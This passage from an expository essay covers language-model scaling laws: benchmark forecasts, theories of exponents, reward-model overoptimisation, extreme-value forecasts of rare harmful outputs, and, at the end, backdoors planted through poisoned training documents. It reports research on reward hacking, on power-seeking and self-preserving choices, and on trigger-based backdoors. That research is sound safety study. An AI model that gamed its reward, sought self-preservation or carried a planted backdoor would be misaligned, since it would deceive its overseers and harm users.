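Their verdict on the strong hypothesis is right for the wording they examined. "New abilities will emerge at some scale" is compatible with any finite number of models that show none, because the next one might. Pachocki's version is a little riskier because he predicts that the abilities will arrive by about 0.68. He could make it riskier still by publishing a list of tasks that current models fail, the number of them he expects a model at 0.69 to solve, and the kind of later training that model will receive.

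The strong hypothesis also includes the falsifiable claim that the abilities are unpredictable. A single accurate forecast, published in advance, of a score that small models did not already reach would count against it. The hinted forecasts for Delphi came close, but van Adrichem and colleagues already had the largest model's score when they designed their method. The strong hypothesis is hard to test because it is not about a specific ability, but a forecaster could choose one to forecast.

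### A forecast with a date and a score

In early 2025, Govind Pimpale and colleagues forecast how well agents, meaning models that work with software tools over many steps, would do on a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a model has to change the code so that it passes the project's tests. They predicted that by the beginning of 2026 the best agents would solve 87 per cent of the problems, and general-purpose agents with little tuning would solve 54 per cent.

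At the turn of the year, developers' best reported scores were a little over 80 per cent, including 80.9 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. With the simple agent program that the benchmark's creators run for all models, the best scores were about 74 per cent. The upper forecast was therefore about 6 points too high and the lower one about 20 points too low.

The best agents were solving about 65 per cent when Pimpale's team made the forecast, so the upper figure implied a gain of 22 points. The miss of 6 points was a little over a quarter of that gain, a mediocre result by the measure applied earlier to the particle-physics losses. The lower forecast failed outright. The team had warned that its method might be too cautious because it ignored the gains from letting models compute for longer when they answer. That explains why the simple agents did better than forecast, but not why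 the best agents fell short.

The misses are weak evidence about the power law, because the forecast did not use one. Pimpale's team projected models' ratings in head-to-head comparisons from their release dates, then converted the ratings into benchmark scores. The lower miss might also be some points smaller if the simple agent program is not what they meant by little tuning. This objection does not apply to the upper forecast, because developers had a strong incentive to report their highest score and none had reported 87.

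## Theories that try to derive the exponents

Every exponent in the preceding sections came from a fit, and a fit does not explain why an exponent is 0.15 rather than 0.30. Physicists and computer scientists have proposed several explanations since 2020, but *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a research agenda, still called the causes "poorly understood" and listed at least three competing accounts.

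A theory of scaling could explain why the loss follows a power law. It could also predict how the exponent changes when the data, network or error measure changes, or compute the exponent from other measurements before anyone trains a series of models. Explaining the power law carries little risk, because the shape was already known and many mechanisms produce it. Computing the exponent is riskier, like predicting the inches of rain in Meehl's example.

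### The dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, began with a simpler problem than language, which was to approximate a smooth function of d variables. (Kaplan also led OpenAI's 2020 sweep of language models.) Suppose a model divides the space of inputs into N small cubes with sides of length s and fits a separate straight-line approximation in each. Then N = s^(−d), so halving the sides takes 2^d times as many cubes. A straight-line fit to a smooth curve misses by an amount proportional to s², so the squared error is proportional to s⁴. Since s = N^(−1/d), the loss is

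L(N) ∝ N^(−4/d)

If the number of cubes grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the exponent for model size is 4/d. Sharma and Kaplan argued that this holds for networks built from ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron that produces piecewise-linear functions. For d they used the intrinsic dimension of the data, the number of independent directions in which the network's internal representation of the data varies. Photographs with thousands of pixels may have an intrinsic dimension of about ten.

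The argument also explains why power laws persist over such long ranges. In 50 dimensions, doubling the resolution takes about 10^15 times as many parameters, so the loss can keep falling smoothly as the model grows by many orders of magnitude, before it resolves all the detail in the data.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula on artificial data with a dimension they could set. A randomly initialised "teacher" network computed a function of 2 to 19 inputs, and "student" networks of increasing size learned to imitate it. The researchers fitted an exponent α to the students' losses and separately estimated the dimension from the distances between neighbouring points in the students' last layer. The estimated dimension was almost exactly 4/α.

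The theory also predicted how the exponent would change with the loss and the teacher. If the loss is the error raised to the power p, the exponent should be 2p/d, and experiments at a dimension of about 7 agreed. If the teacher is the sum of a function of three inputs and a function of six others, a student can learn the two separately, so the exponent should depend on the larger dimension, six, and not the total, nine. This prediction also held. Both predictions were risky because a theory that only explained the power law would have given no reason to expect either result.

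The evidence from real data was weaker. For a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, 4/α matched the measured dimension well, but the network overfitted enough to make the exponent uncertain. The power laws on three other image datasets were less clear.

The formula did not match the results for language. The sweep by Kaplan's OpenAI team gave an exponent of 0.076 for model size, which implies a dimension of about 53. Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of at least 90 in a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. A dimension of 90 would give an exponent of 0.044. They pointed out that 4/d is a lower limit on the exponent, since data with special structure can be easier to learn, so 0.076 does not contradict the theory. But a lower limit is only a directional prediction, and a measured dimension of 200 would also have been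 consistent with it. The first attention layer did have a dimension of 50 to 80, close to the required 53, but they declined to count this as a success because that layer does not predict the next token.

The comparison looks worse once the loss floor is included. In the theory, a language model's loss falls towards a floor set by the inherent unpredictability of the text, so the exponent should describe only the loss above that floor. Kaplan's 0.076 came from a formula without a floor. The refitted Chinchilla formula has one, and its exponent of 0.348 implies a dimension of about 11. The measured dimension is 90 or more, so the estimate is off by a factor of about eight.

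### Exponents of exactly one

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer, Sharma, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two sources of error. If a developer trains a small model of fixed size on more and more data, its predictions approach a limit, and so does its error. The error above that limit depends on which examples happened to be in the training sample, and it shrinks as 1/D, where D is the number of examples. This "variance-limited" error has an exponent of 1 for any dataset and any sufficiently smooth training method. The same argument gives an exponent of 1 for the width of a network when the data is fixed and the width is large.

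The theory predicted an exponent of 1 before any fit. Bahri and colleagues tested this by training models with around 1,000 parameters on much larger datasets, and very wide networks on around 100 examples. The measured exponents were close to 1 across several datasets, network types and loss functions.

The result matters less for planning large runs because developers increase model size and data together, as *Foundational Challenges* points out, and because the exponents measured for language are far below 1. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) calls every power law with an exponent of −1 "trivial".

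The other source of error is limited resolution. A very large model's error on a new input depends on the distance to the nearest training example. In d-dimensional data, that distance shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the argument about cubes applies to examples as well as parameters, and the exponent for data is again about 4/d. In teacher-student experiments, the exponents were close to 4/d. For standard image datasets, Bahri and colleagues described the relationship as "less clear".

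They also altered the data to see what the exponent depended on. Merging the 100 categories of an image dataset into broader groups changed the level of the error but did not visibly change the exponent. Adding random noise to images changed the exponent strongly. Both results fit the idea that a network mainly learns the shape of its inputs, whatever the labels are. But the team reported them as observations and had not calculated the size of the change beforehand.

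### The spectrum of the data

In a linear model, one can compute the exponent without estimating a dimension. The calculation starts from the covariance matrix of the data, which records how strongly each pair of features varies together. Its eigenvalues measure how much of the variation lies along each independent direction, and the list of eigenvalues in descending order is called the spectrum. In many natural datasets, the spectrum falls as a power law, with the i-th eigenvalue proportional to i^(−(1 + k)) for some constant k.

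A linear model trained on D examples can learn roughly the D largest directions. The loss is the sum of the eigenvalues of the directions it has not learned, which is proportional to D^(−k). Limiting the number of parameters has the same effect as limiting the number of examples, so the exponents for data and parameters both equal k. If k is 0.5, training on ten times as much data reduces the loss to 32 per cent of its previous value.

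Bahri and colleagues checked this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using networks with random, frozen weights and training only the last layer. The exponent given by the spectrum approximately matched the measured loss exponents for data and for model size at several image resolutions. The spectrum can therefore supply an exponent before any training, but this test used a linear method on tiny images. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) points out that large language models learn their own features during training, so a theory with fixed features offers limited guidance about them.

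Later models made the same mechanism exactly solvable. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully applied a random-feature model to artificial data with a power-law spectrum. Their solution implies that developers should increase data and parameters in equal proportion, as Hoffmann's team had found by experiment for language models. In this setting, scaling ends because the power law in the data's spectrum covers only a finite range, and the loss stops falling once the model has captured all of it.

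Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, applied the method to a bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous word alone. Word frequencies follow Zipf's law, in which the i-th most common word has a frequency proportional to i^(−α), with α close to 1. The model represents each word by N random numbers, and they derived how its error depends on N, the vocabulary, the amount of data and α. Experiments on two text collections closely matched the predicted curves.

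Their formula predicts that the error stays near its starting value if α is below 1 and N is a vanishing share of a very large vocabulary. Enoch and Dohmatob measured α just below 1, at 0.935 in one collection and 0.944 in the other. However, a real vocabulary of 50,000 words is too small for this limit to apply exactly. The formula predicts squared error relative to an unrestricted bigram model, not the loss of a large language model, and they write that explanations from first principles remain limited even in simple settings.

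### Skills learned in order of frequency

Another theory, from *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), treats what a model knows as a list of separate skills called quanta. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) summarises the theory's three hypotheses: a network learns a number of discrete computations, it learns the most useful ones first, and how often text requires them falls as a power law down the list.

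Suppose the k-th most frequently needed skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−a), and lacking any needed skill adds the same amount to the loss. A model that has learned the first n skills then has a loss proportional to the sum of the remaining frequencies, which is proportional to n^(−(a − 1)). If n grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the exponent for model size is a − 1. The number of training steps needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, so after S steps the model has learned about S^(1/a) skills, and the exponent for training steps is (a − 1)/a.

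In this theory, a model can gain individual skills suddenly while its loss falls smoothly, because the loss averages over thousands of skills.

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on toy datasets and then on language models. They automatically sorted the language models' predictions into skills using gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust the weights, and estimated how often each skill came up in the training text. They "tentatively" found that these frequencies roughly followed a power law with the slope needed to match the measured loss exponent. This test compares the theory with a measured exponent on real text, but only roughly, and the result depends on how the sorting procedure defines a skill.

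The two formulas together allow a stricter check, because a single constant must explain two exponents. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, the exponent for model size is 0.348, so a is 1.348 and the theory predicts an exponent of 0.258 for training steps. Each step in Hoffmann's runs used new text, so this can be compared with the exponent for data, which was 0.366, and the prediction is 30 per cent too low. For Kaplan's exponents the prediction is also too low, at 0.071 against a measured 0.095. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise found that the theory usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. It also notes that the theory gives an exponent of zero for model size when a equals 1, which clearly disagrees with observation.

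One can repair the formula by separating how often a skill occurs from how much it matters. Zhao and Ren give the data exponent as (β − 1)/ζ, where β sets how fast the importance of features falls with rank and ζ sets how fast their frequency falls. With ζ at 1.348, a β of 1.493 reproduces the measured exponent of 0.366. But this only replaces one fitted constant with two until somebody measures β and ζ independently in text.

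### Power laws without power laws in the data

The accounts based on spectra and skills assume that the loss follows a power law because the data does. Barkeshli and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on data without a power law. They generated a graph of 8,192 nodes with about 50,000 randomly placed links, then produced sequences by repeatedly moving from the current node to a random neighbour. Each node was a token, and the transformer learned to predict the next one. Almost all the nodes have a similar number of links, so neither the token frequencies nor the transitions between tokens follow a power law. The inputs also do not lie in a smooth space whose dimension could set the exponent.

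The loss still fell as a power law above a floor, with both model size and data. The team then trained the same type of model on increasingly realistic sequences: some generated from a table of bigram frequencies in web text, some generated by small transformers trained on that text, and some taken from the text itself. The last two columns of the table give the average squared error of the best exponential curve with a floor, divided by that of the power law.

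| Training sequences | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data | Error ratio, model size | Error ratio, data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks on a random graph | 1.03 | 0.75 | 7 | 24 |
| Bigrams from web text | 0.98 | 0.55 | 56 | 390 |
| Output of a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 | 22 | 60 |
| Output of a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 | 11 | 24 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 | 15 | 15 |

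The power law fits better than an exponential every time, but an exponential is a weak alternative, and the ratios vary more than the 50 to 100 that the team gives for data overall.

The experiment shows that the loss can follow a power law even when the data does not. The power law for language models could still come from the data, since different mechanisms can produce the same curve. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that power laws might develop inside the trained network even when the data has none. They also suggest that the power law for model size might disappear if training were perfect at every size. Small models often fail because training does not find a good solution, even though they have enough parameters to represent one.

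No theory had predicted the exponents in the table. For the random graph, the obvious prediction is an exponent of 1, because the task amounts to estimating transition probabilities. A program that counted transitions would have a loss that approached its floor as 1/D. The transformers' exponent was only 0.75. As the sequences became more like language, the exponent for model size fell steadily by about half, while the exponent for data changed less. A general theory would have to explain both trends.

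### An exponent computed from text

Cagnetta and colleagues claim that their theory is the first to predict the exponent of a modern language model trained on natural text. It covers only training limited by data, and it is based on how far back in a text a model can usefully look.

A model can learn that a word influences the word 20 places later only if the training text contains enough examples to tell a real connection from a coincidence. In P tokens of text, the strength of coincidental connections is proportional to P^(−1/2). Real connections weaken with distance n, in proportion to n^(−β). Setting the two equal gives the longest useful distance, which grows as P^(1/(2β)). A longer context also makes the next token easier to predict. The uncertainty above the floor shrinks with the length of the context as n^(−γ). Putting the longest useful distance into this expression gives

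L(P) − floor ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

They measured β and γ on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

For TinyStories, the theory predicts that ten times the data will extend the useful distance 3.7 times and leave 65 per cent of the removable loss. The team trained transformers from scratch on increasing amounts of each text and fitted exponents to their losses. The 95 per cent ranges of the fitted exponents overlapped the predictions in fits to as many as 10 of the first 12 points for TinyStories, and to all 8 for WikiText. The theory also predicts that the learning curves for different context lengths will fall onto a single curve when rescaled by γ and β, and they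 approximately did. This is the more demanding test, because the curves generally failed to line up when β and γ were well outside the measured ranges.

No other theory here comes as close to computing a value for language, but several points weaken the result.

- The uncertainty that remains after n words cannot be counted directly, because long contexts almost never repeat. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore estimated γ from the losses of trained models. They needed one well-trained model where a fit needs a whole series, and different architectures gave consistent values, but γ is not a measurement of the text alone.
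- On WikiText, the connections weaken in two stages with different slopes. The team used the slope for distances up to about 32 tokens, the range that its models could exploit.
- The models' useful distance reached only a few tens of tokens. Current models handle more than 100,000 and train on trillions, and the WikiText exponent may change where the second stage begins.
- The formula describes the loss above a floor, but the team fitted γ to the losses themselves and describes the total loss as a power law. If the floor is substantial, γ and the measured exponents may both be too low, and could still agree with each other.

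Both predicted exponents are far below the 0.366 in the refitted Chinchilla formula, which may be because that formula subtracts a floor. The texts and scales also differ, so the gap doesn't refute the theory, but the comparison also doesn't show whether the theory's formula would give the right exponent for a developer's own data.

### Whether the exponent belongs to the data

According to Barkeshli and colleagues, a common suggestion is that scaling laws come from structure already present in the data. A stronger version holds that the exponent is mostly a property of the dataset. On this view, a network learns the most important patterns first, and a bigger network or a longer run lets it learn less important ones. If the importance of successive patterns falls as a power law, so does the remaining loss. Any architecture flexible enough to learn the patterns will then show a similar curve,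 and a better architecture will mostly lower the whole curve without making it steeper.

There is good evidence that the exponents depend more on the data than on the network's design. Hestness's two language model designs had exponents within about 1 per cent of each other. In Barkeshli's experiments, changing the sequences but not the type of network moved the exponent for model size from about 1 to 0.5. Cagnetta's γ was consistent across transformers and Mamba, which has a different internal design.

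Other results show that the exponents also depend on the network and how it is trained. On the same web text, Barkeshli's two-layer transformers had a model-size exponent of 0.35 with standard settings and 0.50 with a different rule for scaling initial weights and learning rates with network width, although the two sets of runs also differed in batch size and context length. Bahri and colleagues found that networks that learn their own features scale noticeably better than networks with random features. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks to have much worse exponents than deep ones because shallow networks cannot quickly learn to use a long context.

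The mathematics behind the claim is firm only for linear networks, and its extension to transformers is a conjecture. The claim also doesn't explain why natural datasets have power-law spectra. It applies only to architectures that are "flexible enough," and if an architecture is judged not flexible enough just because its exponent differs from the predicted one, no experiment can refute the claim. A fair version would specify in advance which architectures are flexible enough.

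### An empirical law or an unfinished theory

Researchers can reasonably disagree about how much the lack of a derivation matters. On one view, a fitted regularity that keeps yielding accurate forecasts is a respectable empirical law. Boyle found in the seventeenth century that the pressure of a gas is inversely proportional to its volume, and his law was useful long before physicists generally accepted, in the nineteenth, that it follows from the motion of molecules. Marin's forecast for its largest Delphi model was accurate to within 0.2 per cent at 300 times the compute of the fit, without any theory of the exponent. Zhao and Meehl both allow for generalisations that work without a full causal account. Zhao and Ren sensibly limit the claim, writing that an exponent describes "the measured model family over its fitted interval."

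The theories could not have replaced the fit. Suppose a theory gave the exponent in the hypothetical law with a floor of 1.7 as 0.15 ± 0.025, the uncertainty that Cagnetta and colleagues report for WikiText. Even if the floor and the scale factor were known exactly, the forecast loss at 300 units of compute would range from 2.07 to 2.19. It could be off by up to 3 per cent, about 15 times Marin's error.

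On the other view, nobody can say when a law without a derivation will stop holding. Boyle's law fails at high pressure, but the law doesn't include the pressure at which this happens. Kaplan's rule for model size did not hold outside the range of his sweep, and his team had warned that without a theory they could not easily tell when to trust their formulas. A good fit can't reveal such a failure in advance, because nobody has trained the runs that would show it.

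The theories do give reasons for scaling to end, but the reasons differ:

- Maloney and colleagues expect a plateau when the power law in the data's spectrum runs out.
- In Cagnetta's theory, the formula breaks down once the longest useful distance approaches the length of the model's context.
- If the text contains a finite number of features to learn, Zhao and Ren's model implies that the loss eventually approaches its floor exponentially, faster than a power law.
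- Sharma and Kaplan allow that a very large model might have to start resolving further dimensions of the data that smaller models could ignore.

Each of these conditions specifies something to measure, which a fitted curve doesn't. But nobody has measured any of them at the scale of a frontier model, and the known failures, such as the rise in loss when a model trains on the same text too many times, were found by experiment. The empirical law is the better guide to the next run of the same kind, but the objection still holds for runs far beyond any that anyone has checked, and existing theories do not yet answer it.

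### What a derived exponent for language would have to predict

A derivation for language would have to start from measurements of the text and give exponents for both model size and data, which together determine the compute exponent. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, a model-size exponent of 0.348 and a data exponent of 0.366 give a compute exponent of 0.178. Cagnetta's formula covers only data. Sharma and Kaplan's covers model size, but its prediction for language doesn't match the measured exponent.

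The exponents to be derived are not known precisely. Barkeshli and colleagues reanalysed the same Chinchilla runs with a small neural network in place of the formula and got a compute exponent of 0.16. When they fitted each model size separately, the data exponents ranged mostly from 0.3 to 0.6, so a theorist could claim success with either 0.35 or 0.45. A useful derivation would have to determine whether the exponent should vary with model size, and give a value that existing fits do not already allow.

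Such a derivation would also have to predict how the exponent differs between kinds of text. The predicted exponent is higher for TinyStories than for WikiText, but the two ranges are only 0.006 apart, so this was a modest test. Code, legal documents and conversation would offer wider contrasts. The derivation should also explain why the transformers on random graphs had exponents below 1, the value that simple counting gives.

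Knowing the exponent b exactly would not be enough to predict a loss, because the formula L(C) = c + a·C^(−b) has two other constants. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the scale factor a to differ between architectures even where the exponent is the same, so a developer would still need small runs to estimate it. The developer would also need to measure the floor c or have a theory of it. But the small runs would no longer be used to estimate all three constants at once. When they are, laws that agree within the sweep can diverge outside it.

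## Fitted curves for safety-relevant behaviour

Loss and benchmark scores measure how capable a model is. Alignment researchers want to know other things, such as whether a model does what its developers intended and whether it will give dangerous instructions to one user in a million. They have fitted equations to a few such behaviours. Most of these equations predict behaviour from the amount of optimisation, the number of user queries or the amount of malicious text, rather than from model size or compute, so even a very good fit does not forecast how a larger model will behave.

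### Over-optimising a learned reward

Developers often train chat models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model only approximates what people want, so a chat model trained against it for long enough learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

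Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human comparisons would have been too expensive, so they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans and treated its scores as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs and optimised against these proxies.

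They optimised against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chat model writes n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is kept. Reinforcement learning instead trains the chat model itself on the proxy's scores. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy's top choice from 10 answers was "A sponge". From 100 answers it was a remark about tornadoes, which the proxy scored at 0.90, against 0.23 for the sponge. The true reward was 0.48 for the sponge and −0.34 for the tornado remark. The true reward varies erratically on single questions, but its average over many questions rises smoothly and then falls as optimisation increases.

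To put both methods on one axis, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the starting model's. It is the average of ln(p/p₀), where p is the probability that the optimised model gives to one of its own answers and p₀ is the starting model's probability for the same answer. For best-of-n sampling it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. They defined the distance d as the square root of the KL divergence and fitted these curves to the true reward R:

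Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is measured in standard deviations of the true scores and is zero for the starting model. α sets how fast the reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down later. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak for best-of-n sampling at d = α/(2β), with a reward of α²/(4β), and the peak for reinforcement learning at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a reward of β·d.

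The paper shows the fitted constants only in charts, so the table uses invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.16 for best-of-n sampling, and α = 0.5 and β = 0.15 for reinforcement learning.

| Distance d | KL divergence | True reward, best-of-n | True reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.91 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.64 | 1.17 |
| 10.3 | 106 | – | 1.55 (peak) |
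| 15 | 225 | – | 1.41 |

Best-of-n sampling peaks at about 1,400 answers per question. It cannot go much beyond the third row, because a distance of 5 would take about 200 billion answers. The invented constants follow the pattern Gao and colleagues found, in which reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach its peak, but the peak is higher.

### How the constants change with the reward model

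Gao and colleagues kept the chat model at 1.2 billion parameters and varied the size of the proxy. For best-of-n sampling, α and β both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every proxy size and only β changed. A larger proxy has a smaller β, so its peak is higher and comes later. If β kept falling by the same amount with every tenfold increase in size, it would eventually reach zero and the formula would predict that unlimited optimisation does no harm, so the logarithmic trend must end somewhere.

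In the reinforcement-learning formula, the location of the peak is very sensitive to β, because β appears inside an exponential. Raising β by 20 per cent in the example, from 0.15 to 0.18, moves the peak from a KL divergence of 106 to 35 and lowers the reward there from 1.55 to 1.07. For best-of-n sampling, a 20 per cent increase in β moves the peak only from 6.25 to 4.3. A developer who wants to stop training at the peak would therefore need a precise estimate of β for reinforcement learning, the method that developers mostly use.

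The team paid much less attention to the size of the chat model, which matters most for forecasts about future systems. They compared only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, which is too few to fit a law. The larger model gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and true reward was almost the same.

### An advance prediction

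Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000 and only then collected data with n up to 60,000. The formula fit the new data, and they rightly call this "a true advance prediction". The extrapolation is shorter than the range of n makes it look, because d rises only from 2.43 to 3.16.

The extrapolation was still long enough to separate rival formulas. With the example constants, the best-of-n formula gives a true reward of 1.00 at n = 1,000 and 0.93 at n = 60,000. A curve of the reinforcement-learning type through the same rewards at n = 10 and n = 1,000 gives 1.07 at n = 60,000, so the reward is still rising under this formula but has already started to fall under the first. Gao and colleagues judged their predictions accurate, but they show the result in a chart, without a numerical error or a threshold for failure.

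The reinforcement-learning formula has weaker support. The team tried several equations on curves they already had and kept the one that extrapolated best. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, which they acknowledge is probably wrong near the start of training. A version with log(1 + d) avoids this problem but extrapolated substantially worse. They also could not find a satisfactory equation for the proxy's own score, and their fits underestimated it at large distances. This matters in practice because the proxy's score is the one a developer can see.

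The formula does make a risky prediction, which an experiment could easily contradict, but the paper did not test it. If a developer divides the optimisation into k rounds of equal distance, with fresh comparisons and a retrained proxy for each round, and α and β stay the same throughout, the final reward rises by β·d·log k. In the example, using two rounds instead of one would add 1.07 to the peak of 1.55.

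### What the simulated reward leaves out

In the experiment, the true reward is the output of a network of the same type as the proxies, so a proxy's errors are errors in copying another network. Gao and colleagues point out a second gap, between the labels people give and what they want, for example when an answer only looks correct to the person judging it. Their setup does not include this gap, so a developer who optimised only as far as the predicted peak could still be rewarding convincing mistakes. Reward models may also share errors, in which case the large model would not detect some of the small one's faults.

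Gao and colleagues also linked their constants to different causes of failure. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent random noise of equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy's score would be a gain in true reward, and the true reward would never fall. Since it does fall, the proxy must also be inaccurate on answers unlike those it was trained on, and they attributed β mostly to this. They expected neither cause to account for a model deliberately manipulating its reward model, which their models were too weak to do, and they warned that the laws might break down once models can.

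### Later work on the same curve

Some newer methods train the chat model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao's reinforcement-learning formula to such methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for the true reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of Gao's best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a rise followed by a fall, but don't show which of Gao's two formulas fits better.

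Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the constants depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one for the best achievable reward. They assumed that the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the best of m such draws lies at most about σ√(2 ln m) above the average. The KL budget K imposes a similar limit. Together these give

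Gain ≤ σ·√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. The square root of K accounts for the early rise that Gao measured. The result also gives a rule for when to stop, since K should grow like ln(pM). If one answer in 100 is relevant, 300,000 comparisons support a budget of about 8. The limit is steep for developers who hope to buy their way out with more data. If the gain is exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 26 per cent.

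Aouad and colleagues tested how peak reward depends on M with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again labelled by a model, this time with 70 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak reward, against 99.0 for ln M, 80.3 for √M and 57.1 for M. Peak reward clearly does not grow in proportion to M or √M. It is hard to tell √(ln M) and ln M apart. With noisy labels, ln M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better, but with clean labels and larger proxies the tests favoured √(ln M). The evidence for √(ln M) is stronger than a fit alone would provide, because its shape came from a derivation. However, the preferences were simulated, and the bound gives the height of the peak without describing the fall beyond it.

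### Forecasting rare harmful outputs

A developer might test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. A harmful answer that appears once in a million queries will almost certainly be missing from the test and then appear after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, proposed a way to extrapolate from the test to the release.

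They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that draws a refusal nearly every time may still have a probability of one in a million. The test therefore gives a probability for every query, even if no harmful answer appears. The largest of these probabilities matters most after release, since the worst queries account for most of the risk.

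Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It shows that under fairly general conditions the tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues transformed each probability p into the score −ln(−ln p) and assumed that the tail of the scores has the shape called Gumbel. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. The assumption then gives a power law:

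−ln Q(n) = A·n^(−c)

They estimated A and c from the ten highest scores in the test. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of one in a million and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. Then −ln Q falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so it shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in queries. The formula gives a probability of 0.2 per cent for the worst query in 10,000, 1.7 per cent for the worst in 100,000 and 6.5 per cent for the worst in a million.

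For requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, the team generated 100,000 queries per substance. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The table compares the method with one that fits a log-normal distribution to all the test queries instead of only the worst ones. Errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of 10.

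| Quantity forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, which is much less precise than a loss forecast. But the plausible range is also much wider, because these probabilities can differ by many orders of magnitude. Forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72 per cent of the time. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so users of the method should expect occasional very large errors. Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous error here, and the Gumbel method did so 34 per cent of the time, compared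 with 72 per cent for the log-normal method.

The method did better where probabilities were higher. Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 sets of background instructions and measured how often it chose power-seeking, self-preserving or similar options in multiple-choice questions. The method's forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. On questions where no instructions in the test had yet produced the unwanted choice, which are the ones a developer needs to forecast, the errors were closer together, at 0.14 and 0.18.

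These forecasts reached up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test sample. The team split queries it had already generated into test and "release" sets, so it could check thousands of forecasts but registered none in advance. Test and release queries also came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their queries when one fails. The power law describes only what happens when more people use the same model, so a developer has to measure A and c again for the next one.

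This kind of forecast does not seem to be easier for larger models. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) forecast the worst probability at release for eleven pretrained models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, using 44 prompts for each fit. For every model, the forecast was too low at some release sizes, and at the worst of these the true probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast. In the Gemma 3 family, this factor was 55 for the smallest model, 5 for the next and 246 for the largest, with 27 billion parameters. These worst cases overstate the method's typical error, but it is concerning that they are underestimates.

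### A constant number of poisoned documents

An attacker can insert a backdoor into a model by planting malicious documents on public websites that end up in its training data. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker has to control a fixed percentage of the data, 0.1 per cent in one study. This would make larger models harder to attack, because they train on more text.

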